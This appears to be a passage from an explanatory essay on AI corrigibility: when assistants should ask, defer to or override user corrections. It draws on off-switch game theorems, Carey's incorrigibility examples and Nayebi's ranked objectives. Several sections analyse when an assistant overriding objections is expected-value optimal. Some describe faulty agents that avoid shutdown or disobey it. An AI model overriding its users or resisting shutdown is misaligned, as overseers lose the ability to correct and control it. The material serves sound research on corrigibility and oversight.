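REVOIR accounts for this by simulating corrections as well as answers. When users could correct the small model's answers, REVOIR went from 3.9 questions per conversation to 1.7, plus 1.3 corrections, at a medium word limit. At the smallest limit it also asked fewer questions, but the total of questions and corrections rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2. The method that asked questions until entropy was low went from 3.9 questions to 9.9, and users still made about two corrections. That method had no way to account for uncertainty that the user could resolve later.

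All this depends on the user noticing the mistake in time. Suppose a user who corrects the mistake loses 0.2, but the software empties the bin after a month, and a user who hasn't noticed by then loses 20. At p = 0.9, a question is worth 0.02 if every affected user notices in time, and about 0.22 if one in ten does not.

People can miss most of an assistant's mistakes when they can't see what it has done. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), 210 participants judged recorded puzzle moves in which an AI system had chosen a piece from 24 similar ones based on a person's description. When participants saw only the system's usual message, they accepted 78% of the wrong moves and could not tell right moves from wrong ones. If users missed that share of mistakes in the folder example, with L = 1, a question would be worth 0.16, not much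 less than the 0.20 it is worth when corrections are impossible.

Poelitz and colleagues improved the messages by adding precise descriptions of the pieces and expressing doubt about moves they knew were wrong. Participants then accepted only 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the correct ones. But information about which moves are wrong is not available to an assistant, and when the doubts were based on the system's own uncertainty instead, they could do more harm than good.

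An assistant can sometimes avoid both asking a question and being corrected by covering several possibilities in one answer. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, which could refer to the men's team or the women's. In the paper's framework, giving both numbers is better than giving one if the expected gain in accuracy outweighs the extra reading, and asking a question is worthwhile if the gain outweighs the extra exchange. A longer answer might suit someone at a desk but not someone listening while driving.

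Covering several interpretations in one answer also affected the REVOIR tests. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, answering immediately with some reasoning, outscored every method that asked questions. When asked about Santa, it listed four versions of the film and their actors, and the scoring did not penalise length. This approach is less useful for actions, since an assistant can't both delete a file and keep it.

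### What current models do without a procedure

More reasoning does not necessarily make a model better at deciding when to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini with ReAct, a common prompting method that has a model alternate between reasoning and acting. At reasoning settings above "low", it very rarely asked for clarification, and its answers improved little and inconsistently. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The researchers suggest that the models spent the extra effort on improving their answer to the question as they understood it, rather than on checking that understanding.

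Models can often estimate their own uncertainty to some degree, but don't use those estimates to decide when to ask. In the puzzle task, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 could estimate how likely each piece was to be the one the person meant. As instructions went from very detailed to vague, their uncertainty rose and their error rate went from 0% to 77%. Yet they asked for clarification on only 3.5% to 16.7% of turns, and mostly went ahead even when they were least sure. Their stated uncertainty also hardly changed when similar pieces were added, although the error rate rose from 19% to 50%.

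In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) had three models pick out one of three coloured grids from a person's description, and told the models to ask when they were unsure.

| Model | Asked, easiest items | Asked, hardest items | Accuracy without asking, all items | Accuracy without asking, items it later asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
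| GPT-5-mini | 6% | 17% | 91% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 26% | 24% | 77% | 78% |

GPT-5-mini tended to ask about items it would otherwise have got wrong, as a useful policy requires. The larger Qwen model asked more often, but not on the items where it needed help, although on the full dataset it asked somewhat more often about difficult items. The smaller Qwen model almost never asked.

Ali and colleagues also judged only 42% of the larger Qwen model's questions relevant to the task, and many were generic requests to clarify which grid the person meant. The asking rule assumes that an answer settles the matter, but the model's accuracy on the items it asked about fell slightly after a person replied, from 78% to 74%.

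Models can learn to weigh the value of a question against the penalty for asking it, but they don't seem to do so reliably by default. In the prompt, Berant and colleagues gave models penalties for questions and words, and the models failed to adjust to them even when told to reason about which action would score best. After training on simulated conversations with many different penalties, a model with 9 billion parameters did adjust, including to penalties it had not seen before.

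### Coding agents in use

OpenAI's *Model Spec* leaves the model to judge when a question is worth asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied millions of interactions with the company's models, both in its coding agent, Claude Code, and through its public API. As Claude Code's tasks became more complex, the number of times Claude stopped on its own rose faster than the number of times people stopped it. On the most complex goals, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%, according to a summary by the software company Cosmic.

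Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* reports that Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It stopped to collect diagnostic information in 21% of cases and to clarify a vague request in 13%. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context (32%). Many of these exchanges were therefore about facts the user knew and the agent didn't, and would have been necessary even if all users had the same tastes. The frequencies don't show whether the questions were worth asking, because the study did not measure what would have happened without them.

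New users let Claude act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40% and also interrupted more often, according to a summary posted by CFA UK, an investment professionals' association. This would make sense if experienced users catch mistakes more easily, since correcting Claude afterwards would then take them less effort than approving every action in advance. Part of the change has a simpler explanation, though. Claude Code required approval for each action by default, and Anthropic notes, in text reposted by the blog The Greek Courier, that some users may just have been adjusting the settings to suit themselves.

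Anthropic has since changed the default for most individual and team subscribers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a classifier that checks each action in place of the user and is meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside her working environment. When it blocks one, Claude usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks her. In terms of the asking rule, the classifier's decisions depend mainly on L, how bad a mistake would be, and much less on p, the chance that this user wants the action. This is reasonable if an agent can judge reversibility more reliably than it can judge what a particular person wants. But an unwanted, reversible change will usually go through, and the user has to notice it herself.

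## How a confident prior affects the way an assistant treats a correction

When a user corrects an assistant, it already has her response, which it doesn't have when deciding whether to ask a question. She has read the proposal to delete the duplicates and replied "no, leave those", and the assistant has to work out why. She may be one of the few people who need the old copies, or she may have misread the message and thought the assistant was about to delete the report itself. If she misread it, she would be better off if the deletion went ahead.

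### What an objection shows

Suppose deleting the duplicates harms 1% of users, who always object. It benefits everyone else, but 5% of those people object by mistake. Out of 10,000 users, 100 object because they would be harmed and 495 object by mistake. The probability that a user who objects would be harmed is therefore 100/595, or about 17%.

Now suppose each user who benefits from the deletion gains 1 and each user harmed by it loses h. Overriding all 595 objections gains 495 and loses 100h, so an assistant that maximises expected value will override them unless h is more than 4.95. If h is 4, the 595 users gain 95 in total from being overridden, but the 100 who objected for good reason lose 400.

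If the deletion harms 10% of users instead, 1,000 objections are justified and 450 are mistaken. The probability that an objection reflects real harm is then about 69%, and the threshold for h falls to 0.45. The difference comes entirely from the prior, because the users' words and their rate of mistakes are the same in both cases.

A harmed user is 20 times as likely to object as anyone else, so each objection multiplies the odds of harm by 20. That increase may not be enough to overcome an overconfident prior. In an earlier example, 16% of users wanted their duplicates kept, but an assistant that underestimated the spread of preferences put the figure at 1 in 30,000. After one objection, a calibrated assistant would put the chance that the user wanted her duplicates kept at 79%, while the overconfident assistant would put it at about 1 in 1,500. Even if a user's mistaken objections are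 independent of one another, she would have to object four times before the overconfident assistant thought she probably wanted them kept.

An assistant can also ask "are you sure?" before it overrides anyone. With h = 4 and independent mistakes, all 100 harmed users would repeat their objection, along with about 25 of the mistaken ones. The other 470 would withdraw it and gain 1 each, for a total of 470. Overriding everyone would gain 95, and accepting every objection without asking would gain nothing. Asking would be better than overriding even if the question left each of the 595 users worse off by as much as 0.63.

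Asking the user to confirm works less well when her mistake comes from a misunderstanding, because she will probably make it again. She may also lack a fact that the assistant has. In the file example from Garber and colleagues, the user refuses code that would have worked for this reason. Such a user has ordinary preferences and reasons soundly, so the assistant should tell her what it knows.

Her reasons can help too. Suppose half of harmed users would mention a colleague's spreadsheet that links to the copies, and only one in a thousand of the others would. An objection that mentions the spreadsheet raises the probability of harm from 1% to 83%, compared with 17% for a bare "no".

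A bare "stop" can also leave it unclear what the user is objecting to. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) extends the off-switch game to 100 rounds. If the person responds to a proposal by telling the robot to shut off, the robot learns that the proposal was bad, but it has reason to stay on because it might find something better to do in the other 99 rounds. The problem disappears if the person can also say "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game, because an order to shut off then means that the person wants the robot off.

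### Theorem 2 and the noisily rational user

In the example above, users make mistakes at the same rate however much is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a *noisily rational* user, who makes most of her mistakes when little depends on them. She allows an action worth U with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)).

The number β measures how error-prone she is. If β is close to zero, she nearly always chooses correctly. At β = 0.5, she wrongly stops an action worth 1 about 12% of the time, but an action worth 3 only about 0.2% of the time. If β is very large, her decision is close to a coin toss.

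Suppose that the assistant's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Theorem 2 of *The Off-Switch Game* states that the incentive to defer is

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C).

Here π′ is the slope of π, or how quickly the user's chance of allowing the action rises with its value to her. E[π′] is the average slope over the assistant's belief about U. C is the event that the user corrects the assistant by overriding its best guess, and Pr(C) is the probability of that event. If μ is positive, the best guess is to act, so a correction means stopping the action.

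The term |μ|Pr(C) is what the assistant would expect to lose if corrections were unrelated to U, as a shutdown caused by a lightning strike would be. The term σ²E[π′] is the benefit from the relation between the user's decision and U. It is large when the assistant is very uncertain about U and the user responds strongly to what is good for her.

The proof uses a standard property of the normal distribution, that E[Uπ(U)] = μE[π] + σ²E[π′]. The left-hand side is the value of waiting. If μ is positive, acting at once is worth μ, and subtracting this from the value of waiting leaves σ²E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π]). Since 1 − E[π] is the probability that she stops the action, this is the formula in the theorem.

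The following table sets μ and σ to 1.

| Error-proneness (β) | How often she wrongly stops an action worth 1 | σ²E[π′] | \|μ\|Pr(C) | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 0.242 | 0.159 | 0.083 |
| 0.25 | 2% | 0.240 | 0.181 | 0.059 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.178 | 0.303 | −0.125 |

The first row reproduces the earlier result for a user who never makes mistakes. In the last row, the assistant does better on average by acting without her.

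For a noisily rational user, Δ is zero when β = σ²/(2|μ|). At that value, for every amount x, the expected gain from her stopping actions worth −x exactly cancels the expected loss from her stopping actions worth +x. The assistant therefore has an incentive to defer only if

β < σ²/(2|μ|).

An assistant will thus tolerate error-proneness in a user up to a limit proportional to the variance of its beliefs. The next table shows this limit for μ = 1.

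| Standard deviation of beliefs (σ) | Highest β at which it defers | Equivalent rate of wrongly stopping an action worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.24 | 2.5 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.03% |
| 0.25 | 0.031 | About 1 in 80 trillion |

In the two-level model, σ² is τ² + s², and the top two rows match the earlier example, where learning everything about the population reduced s from 2 to 0 and left τ at 1. A user whose habits had not changed could lose her influence over the assistant because it had read more about other people. With a spread of 0.25, the assistant would defer only to a user who was almost never wrong.

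A confident assistant can be right not to defer to a correction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler couldn't judge a problem with its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. The formula treats an adult the same way if the assistant is confident enough about what she wants.

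### Other kinds of mistake

The theorem requires only that the assistant's beliefs are normally distributed, but the figures above also assume that the user makes fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. Wängberg and colleagues' analysis covers any distribution of beliefs and any pattern of mistakes. They represent an error-prone user as someone who sometimes maximises her own payoff and sometimes minimises it. The assistant's choice still depends on the chance that the action is good and on its average gain or loss, but it now also depends on how often the user chooses correctly when the action is good and when it is bad.

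The assistant should act without waiting if

(chance that the action is good) × (chance that she wrongly stops it) × (average gain)

is greater than

(chance that the action is bad) × (chance that she rightly stops it) × (average loss).

This version corrects an error in the condition printed in their paper. In the folder example, the first product is 0.99 × 0.05 × 1 and the second is 0.01 × 1 × h, so the threshold for h is again 4.95. An assistant that would override an objection therefore also gains nothing by waiting for one. If harmed users objected only 80% of the time, the threshold would rise to about 6.2, because waiting is less useful when a harmed user might not object.

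In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon object that people who make mistakes do not usually try to minimise their own payoff. They also note that the robot in that model never learns the person's preferences. In their version, the person first sends the robot a message about her preferences, such as that she likes a risotto with 6.5 units of butter better than one with 3.5. The robot uses a set of these comparisons to estimate how much she would like any recipe, then makes a new one, does nothing or leaves the decision to her. Her comparisons and her final decision both contain random errors.

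As in the original game, an uncertain robot should always defer to a cook who never makes mistakes. If she makes mistakes and the robot is certain, deferring is never best. When the robot is uncertain and the cook makes mistakes, the best choice depends on the size of the uncertainty and the errors. Suppose a new recipe is worth 1 more than the old one on average, with a variance of 1, and the errors in her final decision also have a variance of 1. The formula then gives the benefit of deferring as Δ = 0.220 − 0.240 = −0.02, so the robot should go ahead without her.

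Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned a person's preferences from 30 error-prone comparisons. A robot that kept only its best estimate of those preferences never deferred. Robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes deferred, even when they calculated it only approximately.

In another version of the game, the user cannot tell which of two options she prefers when their values are close, and answers "either". Deferring can then lead to one of two payoffs, each reduced by a small penalty for the imprecise answer. A cautious robot defers only if the worse payoff is at least as good as the best it could do alone, while a more permissive one defers if the better payoff is. A robot that is certain of both values never defers on such a choice, because it can pick the better option itself without the penalty.

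The same difficulty arises when she has several aims. If keeping the duplicates is safer but deleting them is tidier, the model may not rank one option above the other. Benavoli and colleagues expect a robot to defer more often in such cases, since several sets of preferences are harder to learn than one. Their game assumes that both sides know the prior, which they probably would not in practice, and the researchers leave to future work how their results depend on that prior.

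### When departing from orders helps

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and may choose a different action. The robot uses the orders to learn what the person wants. The paper compares it with a robot that always obeys, and calls the difference in average payoff the *autonomy advantage*.

If the robot has a correct prior and a correct model of the person's mistakes, the autonomy advantage is never negative, and it is positive unless she is perfectly rational. The robot can do better than simply obeying because it combines evidence from many orders. If she has chosen to keep her old files twenty times, an order to delete them all is probably a mistake. A more error-prone person eventually gains more from the robot's independence, but the robot takes longer to learn what she wants. As it learns, it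 obeys less often, until it follows only her best orders.

A robot with a prior may refuse even the first order. Milli and colleagues contrast it with a robot that ignores the prior and acts on whichever preferences best explain the orders so far. This second robot follows the first order as long as some possible set of preferences would make it the best choice. It also doesn't need to know how error-prone the person is, whereas the robot with a prior can go wrong if it misjudges this. But ignoring the prior leaves the second robot with less information about a new user.

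Neither robot will follow an order that isn't the best choice under any preferences its model allows. Suppose a user tells an assistant to keep four of the eleven copies in her folder, but its model assumes she cares only about the number of copies kept, with each copy adding the same value. If that value is positive, keeping all eleven is best, and if it is negative, keeping as few as allowed is best. Keeping four is never best, so the assistant always treats the order as a mistake. She may have an obvious reason that the model leaves out, such as four colleagues who each link to a different copy.

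In simulations with ten actions and ten relevant considerations, Milli and colleagues found that robots missing some considerations obeyed too little, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant considerations obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many considerations rather than too few.

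One proposed test for a wrong model has the robot obey a fixed number of orders, ten in the simulations, and check how often its model would have followed each one if it had been the first. A low rate suggests that the model is missing something, so the robot keeps obeying. The test improved results for robots whose models were missing considerations and did not harm the others.

### Preferences the prior leaves out

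Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, points out that the test can miss other faults. Suppose a system can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. If its user repeatedly orders the good action, the system's predictions look perfect and it passes the test. When it then starts choosing for itself, it performs the bad action every time.

Carey also built several small games to show that uncertainty about what a user wants may not make a faulty system accept correction. In one, a safe action is worth 1 to every user. A risky action is worth 2 to half of users and −50 to the other half, and only the user knows which half she is in. In 10% of games, a programming error reverses a sign, so the assistant values the risky action at 2 for one half and 54 for the other. It is still uncertain which half the user is in, but it now rates the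 risky action as better for both, so nothing she says can change its decision. In 5% of games, the error coincides with a user who loses 50, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5, more than the other games can make up.

Letting her order a shutdown doesn't help, because the faulty assistant has no reason to obey. Carey then tries several remedies.

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard-code obedience to shutdown orders | Works: the user can get an average of 0.9 |
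| The same, but the assistant can avoid giving her the chance to shut it down | A faulty assistant avoids it, and the average is negative |
| Also give the assistant a large reward for shutting down | Even a working assistant shuts down, and the average is zero |
| Compensate it for what it expects to lose by shutting down | Works if avoiding shutdown has a small cost, fails if it has a small benefit |

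These examples use a sign error, but Carey notes that a wrong prior could cause the same problems. In the folder example, an assistant's prior might contain only users who gain 1 from the deletion and users who gain 5. The assistant is uncertain which kind of user it has, but both kinds benefit from the deletion. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how well that possibility fits the evidence, so a possibility that starts at zero stays at zero. However many times the user objects, the assistant will still conclude that the deletion benefits them.

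Users whose wishes are rare in text could face a milder form of this. Suppose an oral historian asks an assistant to clean up a transcript, then objects when it corrects the speakers' grammar, because she is studying their dialect. If 1% of users have such a reason but the assistant's prior is 0.1%, it will estimate a 2% chance that she means it, instead of 17%. The threshold for overriding her rises from 4.95 to about 50. An assistant could easily err in this direction, because the models in the earlier tests often gave ranges that were too narrow and predicted unusual people worst.

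A developer might not discover the problem from a record of past objections. If 1% of users are harmed and all of them object, and 5% of the rest object by mistake, then 5.95% object in total. A developer who believed that nobody was harmed would conclude that users object by mistake 5.95% of the time. To find her error, she would need other evidence, such as whether overridden users later restored their files.

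### Improving the prior and keeping its tails

One response is to keep the incentive to defer but give the assistant better beliefs. Its prior should include unusual preferences at roughly their true frequency, and allow for some that nobody has thought of. A small allowance can be enough. If an assistant assigns a 1% probability to the user having a good reason it hasn't considered, an objection raises this to 17%, and a second independent objection to 80%.

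A reader's comment on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* supports this view. The commenter argues that users' mistakes are mostly manageable if the machine knows what kind of mistakes they make and its prior covers enough possible preferences. In the commenter's view, the main problems come from errors in the machine's model of those mistakes or in its prior.

An assistant of this kind can still help a user who has made a mistake, but it needs accurate estimates of how often people object by mistake, how often they have unusual reasons, and how much harm they would suffer. Carey doubts that designers can reliably get these estimates right. Exact reasoning about every possible world and preference is intractable, so designers will have to rely on approximations, any of which could leave out the preference that matters.

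Even a perfect prior would not protect every user who objects for a good reason. With 1% harmed and h = 4, a perfectly calibrated assistant that cannot ask for confirmation will override all 100 such users, because overriding is better on average for the 595 people who object.

### Accepting correction whatever the prior says

The alternative is to make an assistant accept correction however confident it is. Carey suggests a small shutdown module that programmers could check separately. The module would need to override the rest of the system even when the prior or the payoffs were wrong, and the system would need some reason to keep the module and no reason to remove it.

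Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the assistant five separate objectives, ranked in order of priority.

| Rank | Objective | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | +1 for waiting for the user, −1 for acting without her or shutting itself down |
| 2 | Access to the off switch | Penalty for changing the chance that the switch works |
| 3 | Truthfulness | +1 if everything it says is true, −1 otherwise |
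| 4 | Low impact | Penalty for changing what can still be achieved afterwards |
| 5 | The task | Value of the outcome to the user |

The assistant adds these scores together, but the weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can compensate for failing to defer. This requires the value of the task to have an upper limit. The population prior still affects what the assistant proposes, but no longer affects whether the assistant lets the user stop it. Nayebi proves that this holds regardless of what each side knows or how often the user makes mistakes.

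In the folder example, such an assistant would accept all 595 objections. The next table compares the average payoff per user from accepting them all and from ignoring them when h is 2.

| True share of users harmed | Ignore objections | Accept every objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.970 | 0.941 |
| 10% | 0.700 | 0.855 |

If the assistant correctly believes that 1% of users are harmed, accepting every objection lowers the average by about 0.03. If the true share is 10%, it raises the average by about 0.16. Accepting is better if there is more than about a 16% chance that the prior is wrong by this much. An assistant that included that chance in its beliefs would reach the same decision by maximising expected value. Accepting every objection and maximising expected value differ most when the assistant is overconfident about its prior.

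Nayebi also proves that accepting correction doesn't guarantee a good outcome. The user might approve something harmful or stop something she needs. Nayebi uses two conditions from *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) to show that the ranked objectives benefit her on average. The first, vigilance, requires her to stop the assistant whenever, given what she knows, she would expect to be better off if it stopped. She may also stop it unnecessarily, so the 5% of mistaken objections don't violate this condition. The second, caution, requires that stopping the assistant not leave her worse off than some neutral baseline. An assistant that has renamed half the files in a folder before she stops it may fail this condition, because the half-finished job could break her colleagues' links.

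The strongest cases for overriding a user involve a failure of one of these conditions. Milli and colleagues describe a child who accidentally switches a self-driving car to manual control. The child can't judge the danger, and a strict rule of deference could be fatal unless the designers had also decided whose commands counted. In the folder example, accepting a mistaken objection leaves some clutter that the user can delete later, so overriding her would gain much less.

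Supervising the assistant also takes effort. Carey and Everitt note that their approach requires constant supervision. In Nayebi's single-step model, the assistant waits for approval whenever it can, however little is at stake. Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that asks whether to shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion, and conclude that it would be practically useless. A designer could avoid this by letting the assistant use its confidence to decide when to ask, while still requiring it to obey when the user objects unprompted. This would weaken the guarantee, because the user can only object to what she notices.

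In practice, an assistant would also have to learn these objectives from data. Nayebi shows that the chance of a violation in a single decision is at most proportional to the errors in learning and planning, so small errors make a violation unlikely. But the assistant has to recognise a correction. If the user writes "I think I liked it better before", an assistant that is sure she wanted the change might treat this as a passing remark and carry on deleting.

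## What remains uncertain once the assistant knows the person

A user who continues to work with the same assistant gives it more evidence about herself each time she keeps or deletes a file, answers a question, or stops an action she dislikes. The assistant can gradually replace its population prior with beliefs about her. As those beliefs become more precise, it usually has less reason to let her decide.

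### How quickly the incentive to defer declines

Suppose the assistant knows the population perfectly, so its uncertainty about a new user is just the between-person variance τ². It then observes her preference n times, and each observation equals her true θ plus an independent random error with variance v. The precision of a belief is 1 divided by its variance, and precisions add when the assistant combines evidence. If everything follows a normal distribution, the remaining variance is

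Var(θ | n observations) = 1 / (1/τ² + n/v).

With τ² = 1 and v = 4, the remaining variance is 1/(1 + n/4), which is 0.25 after 12 observations. The assistant's estimate is a weighted average of the population mean and the mean of this user's observations, and after 12 observations the population mean has a quarter of the weight. If the population mean is 1 and this user's observations average −1, the estimate is −0.5, so the default changes from deleting her duplicates to keeping them.

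| Observations | Remaining variance | Δ if the estimate stays at 1 | Average Δ over all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.058 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.030 |
| 36 | 0.1 | 0.00007 | 0.012 |

For a user whose estimate stays at 1, the incentive to defer, Δ, falls about twentyfold over 12 observations. The average incentive across users falls much more slowly because many users' estimates change. If the evidence lowers a user's estimate to zero, Δ after 12 observations is 0.20, more than twice its starting value.

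The assistant also becomes less tolerant of the user's mistakes. For example, a noisily rational user might wrongly stop an action worth 1 about 2% of the time. If the assistant's estimate of the action's value to her stays at 1, then after just four observations it no longer has an incentive to defer to her.

These figures are based on the assumption that the errors are independent and her preference stays the same. If she was in a hurry on all 12 occasions, the observations may share one error, and the assistant may learn little more from them than from a single observation.

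### Keeping a measure of doubt about each user

To calculate Δ, an assistant needs to know how reliable its estimate is. Many personalised reward models store only the estimate. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that stores a distribution for each user instead. A neural network turns each of the user's past choices between two responses into a normal distribution over possible preferences. The method then multiplies these distributions, which adds their precisions, as in the formula above.

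The model uses other people's preferences by learning shared styles, such as conciseness or formality, from everyone's choices. The closer a user's distribution is to a style, the more weight that style gets in predicting her choices. If one response's advantage over another differs between her styles, the method moves its prediction towards 50%. Suppose two styles have equal weight, and the first response scores 4 points higher than the second on one style and the same on the other. Its average advantage is 2, with a variance of 4. An ordinary model would give the first response a probability of 88%, but this method gives it 78%.

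The table compares the method with a single model for all users. The calibration gap is the average difference between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies.

| Dataset | Accuracy, shared model | Accuracy, new method | Calibration gap, shared model | Calibration gap, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM (simulated users, most diverse setting) | 90.4% | 95.3% | 0.016 | 0.010 |
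| TL;DR (summaries, 150 comparisons per user) | 60.9% | 62.9% | 0.116 | 0.122 |
| PRISM (conversations with AI systems) | 60.1% | 61.8% | 0.084 | 0.027 |

On PRISM, accuracy rose by only 1.7 percentage points, but the calibration gap fell by about two-thirds. Better calibration could help an assistant decide when to defer even if its best guesses hardly improve. On the TL;DR data, though, calibration became slightly worse.

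The method's uncertainty also varied sensibly between users. It remained quite high for one PRISM user who had consistent preferences but only three comparisons. It was higher for a user whose ten comparisons covered five styles than for one whose ten covered two. But because precisions add, each new choice can only reduce the variance, even if it contradicts all the earlier ones. Lee and colleagues leave preferences that change over time to future work.

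### Preferences on a new kind of question

An assistant may know how a user likes her files organised and still know little about how she wants it to answer her email. In the Twin-2K-500 survey, perfect knowledge of someone's general tendency would leave about 90% of the stable variance in answers to a new question unexplained.

Related questions are more informative. If preferences on two questions have a correlation of ρ across people, knowing a person's preference on one perfectly still leaves a fraction 1 − ρ² of the variance on the other. With a correlation of 0.5, three-quarters of the variance remains. If the between-person variance on the new question is 1 and the estimated value is also 1, Δ is about 0.053 on that question, even if it was close to zero on the old one.

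Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, tested whether assistants with long-term memory can handle such differences. Four simulated users, based on anonymised television characters, each worked with an assistant for 99 sessions set over four months. The users had 14 preferences about how the assistant should behave, including when it should act alone and how it should ask for information. Some preferences differed between work and personal life, and five of each user's settings changed during the test.

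| | No memory | Memory kept in a file of notes | Told the preference directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right setting | 49.6% | 59.2% | 99.0% |
| Right both at work and in personal life, where they differ | 21.8% | 14.4% | 99.5% |
| Right both before and after a change | 11.2% | 25.4% | 98.3% |

Random choices would have been right 45.2% of the time. The notes helped overall, but made the assistants worse at distinguishing work from personal life. In 27% of the cases where a user's preferences differed between the two, an assistant with notes applied the preference from one context to the other. One user had asked the assistant to deal with one task at a time in her personal life. It did the same at work, where she wanted it to organise several topics together. The assistant should still have been uncertain about her preference at work, but the notes led it to treat that preference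 as settled.

Three other memory systems, which search past conversations for relevant passages, did no better than having no memory. They usually found what had happened in earlier sessions but not how the user wanted to be treated. In one case, all the systems had stored a user's objection to an unrequested reminder, but only the file of notes showed it to the assistant before its next decision. A correction can therefore be stored without affecting the assistant's behaviour.

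Assistants also fail to carry over information that does apply. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) describes an assistant that learned of a user's peanut allergy while editing her email, then in a later session recommended a Thai dish topped with crushed peanuts. The paper reports that even the best systems acted suitably on no more than two-thirds of the preferences they remembered.

No memory system can supply a preference that the user has never had a chance to reveal. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, studied preferences, such as a choice of airline seat, that are worth asking about only if the answer will be reused in later tasks. In a simulated test with 20 tasks per user, about a third of the missing preferences worth learning within the agent's limit on questions were of this kind. An agent that considered only the current task learned 5.1% of them,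 while one that also considered later tasks learned 80.3%. Asking about every unknown preference did worse than asking nothing.

### Preferences that change

Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, describe how an assistant should update its beliefs when a user's preferences can change. It first spreads out its old beliefs to allow for a possible change, then narrows them using the latest evidence. In their notation, z is the user's current state, o is the latest observation, and b is the assistant's belief:

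b_t(z_t) ∝ p(o_t | z_t) ∫ p(z_t | z_{t−1}) b_{t−1}(z_{t−1}) dz_{t−1}.

The integral widens the assistant's uncertainty about the user's preferences, and the term before it narrows that uncertainty. Suppose the between-person variance stays at 1, and the correlation between a user's preferences at one observation and the next is 0.95. With the same observation error as before, the assistant's variance never falls below about 0.44, roughly what five observations of an unchanging preference would leave. It rises back to about 0.50 by the next observation. If the estimated value is 1, Δ is about 0.025 at that point, however long the assistant has known the user.

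Calculating these probabilities exactly is intractable for ordinary conversation, so Lu and colleagues trained a model to write short records instead. Each record contains a claim about the user, the evidence for it, the situations it covers and whether it still holds. A request for oat milk might be recorded as applying to one delivery only, and a liking for spicy food might be marked as withdrawn. Agents using these records did better than agents using other memory systems on two benchmarks in which users' preferences change. The records don't include a value for Δ, but they do show whether a claim is based on a repeated statement or a single choice.

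Recording the evidence also matters because an assistant may otherwise mistake its own suggestions for the user's wishes. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that offers to decline all future sales pitches. One user accepts, while another changes the subject. When a similar pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it for the first user and ask the second.

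In their tests, no combination of model and memory system got both decisions right in more than 23% of such pairs. Giving the agents the full conversation history didn't solve the problem. When the researchers added the assistant's past proposals to one agent's memory, it had more information about the conversations but no more evidence that the user had agreed, and the share of ignored proposals it carried out rose from 26% to 53%.

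### Wishes the user has not yet formed

Sometimes the user can't tell the assistant what she wants because she doesn't know yet. Suppose 70% of users would value a new folder layout at 2 and the rest at −2, but nobody can tell which group a user is in until she tries it. The average value is 0.8, so every user approves the layout when the assistant proposes it. Δ is zero because the user knows no more than the assistant does.

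Now suppose that she can try the layout for a day, at a loss of 0.1, and then undo it. The 30% who dislike the layout avoid a loss of 2, for an average gain of 0.6, or 0.5 after subtracting the loss from the trial. Deferring therefore becomes worthwhile once she can find out what she wants before her decision is final.

In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) tested how people find out what they want by asking 25 participants about ten features of a sweater they might buy. Participants could state a preference at once, ask to see examples, or ask for an explanation. Every participant needed help with at least one feature. They went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. The study did not test whether these preferences lasted or led to better purchases.

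Saracay and colleagues then had language models advise simulated shoppers who learned in the same way. After five turns of conversation, shoppers picked the right item at most 56% of the time with any model in any of the three product categories. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, accuracy was 27.6%, compared with 94.3% when the model had all the shopper's preferences from the start. The models could often find suitable items but did too little to help shoppers recognise them.

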